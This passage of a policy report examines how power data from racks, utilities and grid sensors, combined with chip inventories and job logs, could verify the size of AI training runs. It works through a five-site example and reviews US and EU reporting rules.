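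Both options work well when the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks. Kimpson and colleagues concede that when the storage sits inside each rack, the meter must be closer to the chips than their method assumes.

Unfortunately for the verifier, engineers most want the storage at the rack. Choukse and colleagues consider it the best place because the equipment that converts alternating to direct current is already there, and because smoothing the load at the rack protects everything upstream. A failure in one rack's storage also barely affects the rest of the site. In *What technologies are competing to solve the power challenges*, E Source expects many operators to keep their main batteries in a separate room or outside the building, but says that some capacitors will be at the rack in any design. NVIDIA says it is also bringing its new power supply to the older GB200 racks.

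Measuring power inside the rack is physically possible. NVIDIA put instruments on both sides of a power supply and still saw the power swings on the chip side. A verifier would need an equivalent meter that the operator couldn't alter, installed in equipment that the operator or its customers own.

The detector might not need a meter in every rack. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so the example run would fill about 180 racks if it used 13,000 of these newer chips. If those made up half the racks at a site, ten racks chosen at random would all miss the run only about once in a thousand times. The sample would have to be unpredictable, since an operator who knew which racks had meters could give them other work. Metering a sample of racks could reveal the run's rhythm, but measuring its total energy would still require a meter for the whole site. Nobody has yet tested the detector on rack-level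 data.

Dummy work and power floors raise the chips' own draw during the quiet part of each iteration, so even a meter beside the chip records a smoother pattern. Some of the rhythm may survive because even the highest floor leaves room for power to vary. In a similar simulation, Kimpson and colleagues raised the low phase of each iteration toward the high one, and the detector still found every run. Cooling and other loads at a real site could make the weaker signal harder to find.

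These two remedies also make energy totals harder to interpret. If a 90% floor raised the example site's total energy use by 10.5%, the run would use about 10 GWh more without performing any additional useful operations. At the same efficiency, a separate run of 10^25 operations would need slightly less, 9.7 GWh. A verifier that attributed the extra energy to smoothing could therefore miss a run large enough to cross the EU's threshold, unless it knew the floor setting and how much energy the floor had added.

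## Which power data authorities can obtain

Utilities, grid operators and energy agencies already collect power data on data centers. Most of it is measured at or near the grid connection, so on-site batteries or generators can make it differ from what the chips draw. The records also vary in how detailed they are and how soon an authority could see them.

| Record | Time between readings | Usual holder | Delay | What it could help establish |
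|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | A year | Energy agency | Months | That a large site exists, and a loose upper limit on its compute |
| Utility interval data | 15 minutes to an hour | Utility | Days to weeks | The same, with a tighter limit and the times of long pauses |
| Demand-response telemetry | Seconds to minutes, depending on the program | Utility or grid operator | Seconds to minutes | When the site responded to a grid request |
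| Fast grid sensors | A thirtieth of a second or less | Transmission utility | Almost none, if the sensor transmits continuously | Whether the work has the rhythm of training |

None of these records can show which training run the work belonged to.

### From yearly totals to readings every few seconds

An annual total can hide a training run. A site that draws 45 MW for the example run's 90 days and idles at 10 MW for the rest of the year uses about 163 GWh, the same as a site that draws 18.6 MW all year.

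The totals companies publish are even less specific. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, a June 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that most of the largest operators publish one electricity figure for the whole company. Amazon's could include its warehouses and grocery stores. Of 13 major AI data center operators in a 2024 review, only Google disclosed the electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centers separately from the rest of the business. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, calculated the main national estimate from equipment shipments and models of how much power each device uses, rather than from meter readings.

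Interval data is much more detailed. At one reading every 15 minutes, the example run would produce 8,640 readings, enough to show when it started, stopped or paused for several hours. But averaging over 15 minutes erases the one-second rhythm, even if the utility shares the data quickly. The utility also sees only the site's total, so it can't tell how much goes to computing and how much to cooling, as ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure* points out.

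Telemetry from demand response programs can be faster, but it covers only the sites that take part. Many grid control systems update every one to five seconds, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. Even one reading a second is too slow for the cadence detector, which needs at least two, and more than 3.4 to measure the fastest cadences at their true frequency. The telemetry is more useful for timing a site's response to a request. A verifier should ask for the metered draw, since the reduction the utility credits to the site also depends on an estimated baseline.

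### Fast sensors on the grid

Transmission utilities use phasor measurement units (PMUs) to watch for oscillations. A PMU samples the alternating voltage and current thousands of times a second, then estimates the size and timing of each wave. It reports these estimates 30, 60 or 120 times a second. On a balanced three-phase connection, they give the power directly:

P = 3VI cos φ

where V and I are the effective voltage and current in each phase, and φ is the angle by which one wave lags the other.

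*Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins 2026), the US Energy Department's account of the report by Chatterjee and colleagues, describes PMUs as excellent for slow oscillations but unreliable for fast ones. A PMU filters its measurements to isolate the grid's 60 Hz wave, and the filter also makes fast changes in power look smaller than they are. The technical standard for PMUs requires them to measure oscillations accurately only up to about 2 Hz in one class of device and 5 Hz in the other.

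This weakness matters much less to a verifier than to engineers protecting turbines, because the cadence detector searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Chatterjee and colleagues compared PMU estimates with the underlying waveforms in a simulation. In the PMU data, a 4.8 MW oscillation at 20 Hz appeared to be below a 3.5 MW limit, while a 1 Hz oscillation was the same size as in the waveforms.

Fast oscillations can still mislead a verifier. In October 2024, a PMU at the grid connection of a cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas recorded a 25 MW oscillation at 7.5 Hz. A recorder at the same location, taking 1,200 samples a second, showed that the oscillation was really 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The PMU sent only 30 reports a second, too few to capture an oscillation that fast. At that rate, a 29 Hz oscillation would appear at 1 Hz, within the detector's range. The PMU's filter would weaken this false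 signal but might not remove it.

A continuous point-on-wave recorder stores the voltage and current samples themselves, typically thousands a second, so it preserves both slow and fast oscillations. However, it produces a large amount of data. In a pilot, Dominion Energy collected 960 samples a second from 66 substations, which came to 3.9 terabytes a day, or about 59 gigabytes per substation. Sending a day's data to central servers took several hours, even over links of one gigabit a second.

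Many existing recorders save data only when a disturbance triggers them. They could miss a training run because its steady power swings may never cross the trigger level.

The Energy Department's account recommends combining PMUs with waveform recording. Chatterjee and colleagues describe systems in which a computer near the recorder analyzes the waveforms continuously and sends the control center only the frequency, size and duration of any oscillation. The full recording stays on site for closer study.

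A verifier looking for training runs would need far less data than a grid engineer. Four power readings a second, enough to cover the detector's whole search range, take up about 1.4 megabytes a day at four bytes each. A utility could calculate these readings from either kind of sensor and store them for years at little cost. It would have to keep them even when no alarm went off, because a run too small to disturb the grid could still matter to the verifier.

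### Are there fast sensors at data centers?

Some data centers have fast sensors at their grid connection, as the Texas case shows, but Maksimov writes that most large loads have no real-time monitoring equipment. Investigators studying a sudden drop in demand often have to use recordings from nearby sensors. These may also pick up other customers' power use, which makes it harder to attribute a rhythm to one site.

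Chatterjee (2026), in *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, recommends measuring at the point where the site joins the grid. There is no sampling guideline specific to data centers yet, but for solar farms, batteries and similar plants, NERC recommends at least 64 samples per cycle (3,840 a second), which would be more than enough to record the cadence.

New limits on power swings may lead utilities to install more of these sensors. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposals:

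- American Transmission Company, a Midwestern utility, would limit repeated swings to 25 MW.
- ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, would not allow repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds.
- On Long Island, the proposed test for oscillations between 5 and 55 Hz requires at least 600 waveform samples a second and does not accept PMU data.

Without smoothing, the example run's 13 MW swings would break the proposed ERCOT limit but not the Midwestern one. If the operator spread the run over five sites, each site's power would swing by about 2.6 MW, within both limits. A system that reports only violations would then have no record of the run. Operators who use storage to meet the limits could also smooth out the rhythmic power swings just as better sensors become available to detect them.

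### What current rules require

The US has no mandatory national survey of data center electricity use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 and identified 196 companies operating data centers in the areas they covered. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. In its notice, the EIA doesn't list the questions or say whether answering would be mandatory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

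The first survey would take place in 2027 and cover the previous year, so a training run that ended in January 2026 would not appear in a response until at least 11 months later. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures under a federal confidentiality law. Without the respondent's consent, that law allows individual responses to be used only for statistical purposes, which exclude regulation and law enforcement. Even an accurate response therefore could not be used to check a particular developer's compliance.

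Other measures would collect information through the electricity industry. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that requires the EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, an existing industry survey. It also reports that FERC has approved a requirement that utilities in PJM list customers drawing 50 MW or more in a large-load registry.

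NERC is writing the first reliability standards for computing loads. FERC (2026) ordered it to file them by 31 December 2026, along with criteria for which loads must register. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. NERC (2026) has released drafts for comment, including one standard on operational data and another on disturbance monitoring. The disturbance monitoring standard could put fast recorders at more large sites, depending on its final terms.

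How useful these standards are to a verifier will depend on their size threshold. In April, NERC proposed registering loads of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kilovolts and contain over 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. 商傳媒 says the version now before FERC covers loads of 50 MW or more at 100 kilovolts and above. The April proposal would cover a site that drew only the example run's 45 MW, but the later version would not.

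NERC's May 2026 alert required utilities and other companies registered with NERC to report on their progress by 3 August, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains. Most data center owners are not registered, so the alert does not fill the gap. In June, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large loads. These orders do not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

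Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law behind Texas's remote-disconnection rule for loads of 75 MW or more, also requires operators to tell their utility about on-site backup generation. In an emergency, ERCOT can order these sites to either reduce their demand or switch to backup power, so the order doesn't show whether the chips stopped. The law does not require operators to identify their workloads.

The European Union already requires annual reporting from data centers. As adopted in 2024, Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 covers those with at least 500 kW of installed computing power, except sites used exclusively for defense or civil protection. Operators report each site's total energy use and the share used by computing equipment, which removes some of the uncertainty about cooling. The Commission publishes totals by country and for the whole EU but keeps figures for individual sites confidential.

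| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Smallest site covered | Who receives the data | Separates training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-872 survey | Proposed | 1 MW of computing equipment | EIA | Questions not yet published |
| Large-load registry in PJM | Approved | 50 MW | Grid authorities | No such requirement reported |
| NERC standards | Proposed | 50 MW | Grid operators and utilities | No such requirement reported |
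| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force | 75 MW | Utilities and ERCOT | No |
| EU data center reporting | In force | 500 kW of computing equipment | National authorities and the Commission | No |

If the example run were split across five dedicated sites at 9 MW each, only the EIA survey and the EU rule would cover those sites. These are also the two measures that collect only annual figures.

Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can also request the energy figures that developers document for each model, while the data center rule produces a separate total for each site. Both sets of figures come from the companies, but an inconsistency between them could give officials a reason to investigate.

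### The proposal to report training separately

ARI wants Congress to require a more detailed survey. Under Maksimov's proposal, the EIA would require every data center to report standardized figures on computing equipment, cooling, power delivery and on-site generation. AI data centers would also report training and inference separately. FERC and NERC would bring large loads under the reliability standards, so that grid operators would receive real-time and day-ahead consumption data.

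Maksimov mainly aims to help plan the grid. Training and inference change a site's demand in different ways, so planners need different reserves for each. Maksimov also points out that large computing loads can move between sites in response to prices or emissions limits, and that utilities can't forecast these moves without knowing their cause. The same information would help a verifier interpret a flexible site's power data. Figures for on-site generation would be especially useful, because the utility meter may not record that energy.

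Operators object that the details are proprietary. Competitors could infer from a sharp rise in a company's electricity use for training that it was preparing a new model. Maksimov replies that the EIA could anonymize and aggregate the figures before publishing them, and ARI suggested in an earlier article that a third party do the anonymizing. This answers the commercial objection well, but anonymous national totals would not help a verifier, who would need confidential access to each site's figures and a legal right to use them for enforcement.

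Security is a stronger objection to fast data than to annual totals. A live record of a site's power, combined with its protection settings, might help an attacker choose when and how to disrupt the site. Detailed power data can also reveal what kind of work the site is doing. An authority could reduce these risks by keeping the readings at the site and releasing only a result, such as whether the power draw showed a training rhythm. It would then have to trust the software that analyzed the readings.

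The cost of a basic survey looks small. The EIA estimates that its proposed form would cost respondents $1.16 million a year in total, or about $830 per response. Reporting by workload would cost more because operators would have to classify jobs and measure their energy separately. Colocation companies often don't know what their tenants are running.

*Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests limiting this burden by holding a voluntary trial before any mandate and by setting reporting thresholds, such as 10 MW of computing equipment or a specified compute budget for a model. Small developers could report through their cloud providers. A 10 MW threshold would include the example run at a single site, but it could exclude all five 9 MW shares if the run were split across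 sites.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, which is technically inference but is done for training. If generating these attempts used 40% of the example run's electricity, an operator who classified it as inference would report 58 GWh of training instead of 97 GWh. The site's total would still match the utility bill. The survey would need a precise definition of training, and auditors would need job records to check that operators followed it.

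### When the other party is a rival state

A domestic regulator has some protection against false reports. It can compare an operator's figures with the utility's bills, demand the underlying records and penalize anyone who falsifies them. The utility is usually a separate company that needs accurate measurements to charge for electricity and keep the grid stable.

These safeguards may not exist between rival states. The government under inspection might own both the data center and the utility, or be able to make them report matching false figures. It could also withhold records on security grounds. The EU exempts defense sites for ordinary domestic reasons, but a similar exemption in an international agreement would exclude some of the sites a rival would worry about most.

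Voluntary data exchange could still be useful as a declaration. Each side would commit to figures that inspectors could check later, and a contradiction would be evidence that something was wrong. But consistent figures would be weak evidence of compliance if one government controlled all of them.

Independent meters would provide better evidence. The states could agree on a design, let inspectors install and seal the meters, and have each meter sign its readings so that nobody could change them unnoticed. A signature shows which meter produced a reading but not what the meter was connected to, so inspectors would still have to check the wiring, including any batteries, generators or additional grid connections.

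A rival without access to the site could try to detect training from elsewhere on the grid, but a run as small as the example would be hard to find. In Ko and Zhu's simulation, about 1.4 GW of fluctuating load moved the frequency at the worst-affected generator by up to 0.2 Hz. If the effect were proportional to the load, the example run's 13 MW swings would move it by only about 0.002 Hz, even under those favorable conditions. The observer would then have to trace that signal to one building. Power monitoring at this scale therefore depends largely on access, which rival states would have to negotiate or obtain secretly.

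## Checking power data against other records

A verifier can fill some of the gaps in a power record by comparing it with chip counts, job logs, network traffic and what employees report. Two studies describe in detail how this might work.

### Two plans for combining evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that:

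- the declared work really ran
- the declared work follows the rules
- known data centers did no other large-scale work
- nobody is hiding a large data center

They describe six "layers" of evidence: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors outside the chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually cover all four tasks, so that the system still works if one layer fails.

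Power meters are part of the layer of outside sensors and help with only one task, finding undeclared work at known sites. The layer's other tasks rely on re-running samples of the declared work, testing the resulting models, and tracking chips from the factory onward.

The meter supports what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, which means checking that the declared work explains nearly all the computing the chips did. In one version, the verifier uses meters to count the hours when chips were active, then compares them with the hours the declared work should have needed:

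expected chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

For the example run, this gives 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. But the verifier has to guess what utilization the operator could have reached. If it assumes 50%, the run should have needed only 56 million chip-hours, and an honest operator that reached 40% has to explain the other 14 million. If it assumes 40% and the operator reached 50%, the operator could use those 14 million chip-hours for 2.5×10^25 undeclared operations. Baker and colleagues would assume high utilization and, if necessary, help operators reach it.

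*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies more on physical access. Inspectors count the chips, cameras monitor them between visits, and operators keep a registry of what the chips did. Inspectors can also calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare that with the meter reading, which might reveal undeclared chips. The comparison is difficult in a building that mixes old and new chips, or AI with other computing.

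Scher and Thiergart also suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. An inspector would read the code for approved work while recording its power pattern, then monitor only the power until the pattern changed. This resembles Kimpson's check, which was fitted to declared work, except that here the inspector has read the code that produced the reference recording.

Most of the technical methods in both studies need years of development. Inspections could begin now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring, but a meter can record power use between visits.

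| Record | What it adds | Whom or what the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter and grid requests | Electricity bought, and reasons for some changes | The utility |
| Chip-side meter | Electricity used, whatever its source | Whoever built, installed and sealed the meter |
| Chip inventory and inspections | A limit on how much computing is possible | The inspectors, and the cameras between visits |
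| Job declarations | Which run the work belonged to | The operator, until someone checks |
| Re-running samples | Evidence that declared work produced the claimed results | The computers that repeat the work |
| Network records | Which chips worked together, and on what data | The makers of the taps |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and false records | Employees' knowledge and honesty |
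| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no cooperation from the operator | The intelligence agency |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures a cluster's network traffic. This traffic is raw evidence that the verifier still has to compare with the declared work.

Using human sources requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of similar size would depend on many people's silence. This safeguard against secrecy weakens as AI takes over more of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels for whistleblowers, along with search warrants and monitoring of public sources.

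### One month at five sites

Suppose a developer spreads the example run over five sites that each draw 9 MW. In 30 days, each site uses 6.48 GWh, and together they use 32.4 GWh. Each site processes 20% of every batch of data.

During a heat wave, the utility asks Site A to halve its draw for six days. The developer lowers Site A's share of each batch to 10% and raises Site B's to 30%, using spare chips there. This moves 4.5 MW for 144 hours, or 0.65 GWh, a tenth of Site A's work for the month. If both sites use the same chips and switch off the ones they don't need, their combined electricity use for the month stays at 32.4 GWh.

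The other sites also have complications. The table shows the month's records in GWh. The "declared jobs" column gives the verifier's estimate of the energy those jobs should have used.

| Site | Bought from the grid | Battery or generator record | Chip-side meter | Declared jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.83 | None | 5.83 | 5.83 | Explained by the grid request |
| B | 7.13 | None | 7.13 | 7.13 | Explained by the work from Site A |
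| C | 6.52 | Battery lost 0.04 | 6.48 | 6.48 | Explained by the battery record |
| D | 6.48 | None | 6.48 | 5.83 | Inquiry: 0.65 without a declared job |
| E | 6.48 | None | 7.13 | 6.48 | Inquiry: 0.65 from an unknown source |

The grid request explains why Site A's draw fell, but not where the work went. To trace the work, the verifier needs the job log, which records each site's new share of it, and hourly readings that show Site B's draw rising as Site A's fell. At Site C, the battery supplied 0.36 GWh and took 0.40 GWh to recharge, and this 0.04 GWh loss accounts for the whole difference between the two meters.

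The extra energy at Site D could have an innocent cause, such as a failed job that nobody logged or extra cooling in the heat. The verifier's estimate of what the declared jobs should use might also be wrong by 10%. At the example's efficiency, 0.65 GWh is enough for 6.7×10^23 operations, which is well below most legal thresholds. But the same discrepancy at all five sites for three months would be enough for 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. The verifier should therefore keep a running total of the discrepancies, even if it accepts each month's explanation.

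Site E is more worrying because the discrepancy doesn't depend on an estimate of efficiency. Two meters disagree by 10%, while billing meters are commonly accurate to 0.5% or better. Either a meter is faulty or the site has a power source the operator hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

A verifier who saw only the utility bills would miss both problems. The bills add up to 32.44 GWh, just 0.1% more than expected.

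Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then request more intrusive access. In extreme cases only, it would demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation. The verifier might only need to request Site D's logs of failed jobs, but it would probably need to visit Site E.

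### Why matching totals do not prove that the declared work ran

Even if every figure in the table matched, the developer might have trained a different model from the one it declared. Undeclared work uses extra energy if it runs in addition to the declared work, but it may not if it replaces that work. The limit on undeclared work in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* therefore holds only if the declared work ran.

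Chip counts, battery logs and grid requests can't settle this either, because they describe the equipment and its electricity supply. The verifier needs evidence from the computation itself. If the operator saves intermediate versions of the model, the verifier can repeat randomly chosen segments of the run and check whether the results approximately match.

Suppose the operator declares 1,000 equal segments, 100 of which never ran. If repeating a segment always reveals whether it ran, a verifier who repeats 30 segments chosen at random has only about a 4% chance of missing all the false ones. For the example run, repeating 30 segments would take 3×10^24 operations, or about 1,000 trusted chips running for 90 days.

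Real tests would be less reliable. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake results that pass, and researchers don't yet have a complete defense. The verifier also has to check how much computing the declared work needed. If the operator overstates this amount, the declaration will seem to explain energy that went to something else.

### Harder cases

An undeclared site has no job log to compare with a meter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW but might miss smaller ones, including each 9 MW site in the example. It also cites an Epoch AI catalog that locates only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although the catalog covers only large facilities.

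Both plans therefore put more weight on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work if an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips, but the entire example run needs only 32,000. Tracking also has limits, because one 9 MW site would need about 6,400 chips, or 0.03% of the world total, and only an extremely accurate global inventory would reveal that they were missing. Employees or suppliers might be a better source of evidence.

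With a rented cluster, the provider usually has the power readings and the customer knows what the chips were doing. Suppose a customer rents 6,400 chips for 30 days and says they were idle for a tenth of that time. The power readings can help check this claim because idle servers draw only about a quarter as much power as servers that are training. If the claim is true, the servers should have used about 8% less energy than if they had been training the whole time.

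If the records show a violation, the verifier must still decide who is responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, so that a provider's silence could be evidence of its involvement. That inference seems fair when the discrepancy is large and obvious, but a provider that can't see its customer's code could easily miss a small one. Checking customers' identities would help the verifier add up what one developer rents from several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes independent audits of the identity checks that chip exporters carry out, and regulators could extend these audits to cloud companies.

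Power data also can't show whether several permitted training jobs on the same meter are parts of one larger run. Suppose a site runs ten small training jobs of 10^24 operations each. They use 9.7 GWh in total, which a 9 MW site could supply in 45 days. If the jobs produce ten separate models, each is well below the threshold of 10^25 operations, but if each job continues training the previous job's model, together they reach it. The energy is the same in both cases, so the verifier has to check which saved model each job started from.

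Network limits could make it harder to combine small jobs. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. At the example's efficiency, one group could perform only about 4×10^23 operations in 90 days. The slow connections would still let a finished model answer text requests but would make conventional training across groups impractical. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that training methods that need less communication could defeat these limits.

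Records may also be late or missing. If Site C's chip-side meter fails for three days, the verifier loses readings for about 0.65 GWh, as much energy as is unexplained at Site D. It can calculate a replacement figure from the utility meter and the battery's records, if it trusts them. Otherwise it should treat the energy as unknown rather than assume the site behaved normally.

Reporting delays matter more when work moves between sites. If Site A's readings arrive immediately and Site B's take three weeks, work moved from A to B will look like work that was cut until B's readings arrive. A late job log is also less convincing, because an operator who has seen the meter readings could write a log to fit them. To prevent this, the operator could submit a digital fingerprint of its log every day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the log afterward.

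### How much proof each use needs

A power reading can justify an inspection without proving a violation, but false alarms can overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose a country has 2,000 sites, and four of them host large undeclared training runs. Each month, a power check flags three of the four and 1% of the other 1,996. Inspectors receive about 23 alarms, of which 20 are false, so each alarm has a 13% chance of being right.

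Other records could shorten the list. Suppose inspectors use grid requests, battery records and job logs to clear 18 of the 20 innocent sites, but also wrongly clear one of the three real cases. They would then visit four sites a month, two of which had undeclared runs, and make 48 visits a year instead of 276. However, they would miss half of all real cases each month.

Flexible demand could cause many false alarms at once. If utilities asked 400 sites to cut their power use during a heat wave and 5% of the responses looked suspicious, inspectors would get another 20 alarms in one day. Access to records of the utilities' requests would therefore be most useful when the grid was under strain.

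To enforce a legal reporting duty, a regulator needs evidence about a particular model. Suppose a developer reports that a model took 8×10^24 operations, but the chip-side meters recorded 13 GWh during the job, enough for 1.3×10^25 operations. The difference might come from failed runs or other jobs, so it would be a good reason to demand the job records but would not be enough to show that the model crossed the EU's threshold.

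A reading of only 5 GWh would support the developer's account more strongly, if the chip inventory ruled out chips twice as efficient as those in the example.

Certifying that a state complies with a treaty is much harder, because the verifier has to rule out violations everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification at declared sites. It combines measurements of power, heat and network traffic with declarations and repeated samples of the work.

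Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting undeclared work at known sites but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden site, a state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site, and better meters at the known sites would hardly improve the overall chance of detection.

Scher and Thiergart say verification and enforcement should make violations far harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. But they estimate that a state might be able to disguise training in simple measurements such as power draw by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%. A normal power record is therefore weak evidence that a determined state is complying.

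### What power adds when other records exist

There is a good argument that a verifier with all these other records would hardly need power data. A chip inventory shows the most computing a site can do, and network records show which chips worked together. Re-running samples tests the declared work directly, while power data gives only a loose estimate of how much computing took place. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips instead of electricity, partly because electricity has so many other uses. They also think power data separates training from inference too coarsely to complete any of their four tasks.

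This argument assumes that the verifier can trust the other records, but many of them come from chips and software that the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that the protected hardware and software needed to make chip readings trustworthy don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies, including features meant to keep computations private. Network taps avoid some of these problems, but the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign equipment beside the chips.

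An outside meter is simpler, and a verifier could add one to an existing site. Its readings don't pass through the operator's chips or software, and they reveal much less about a model than its code or training data would. The verifier still has to trust the meter's maker and check the wiring, but it doesn't have to rely on the operator to report the site's electricity use. At Site E, the utility bill matched the job log, and only the chip-side meter showed a problem.
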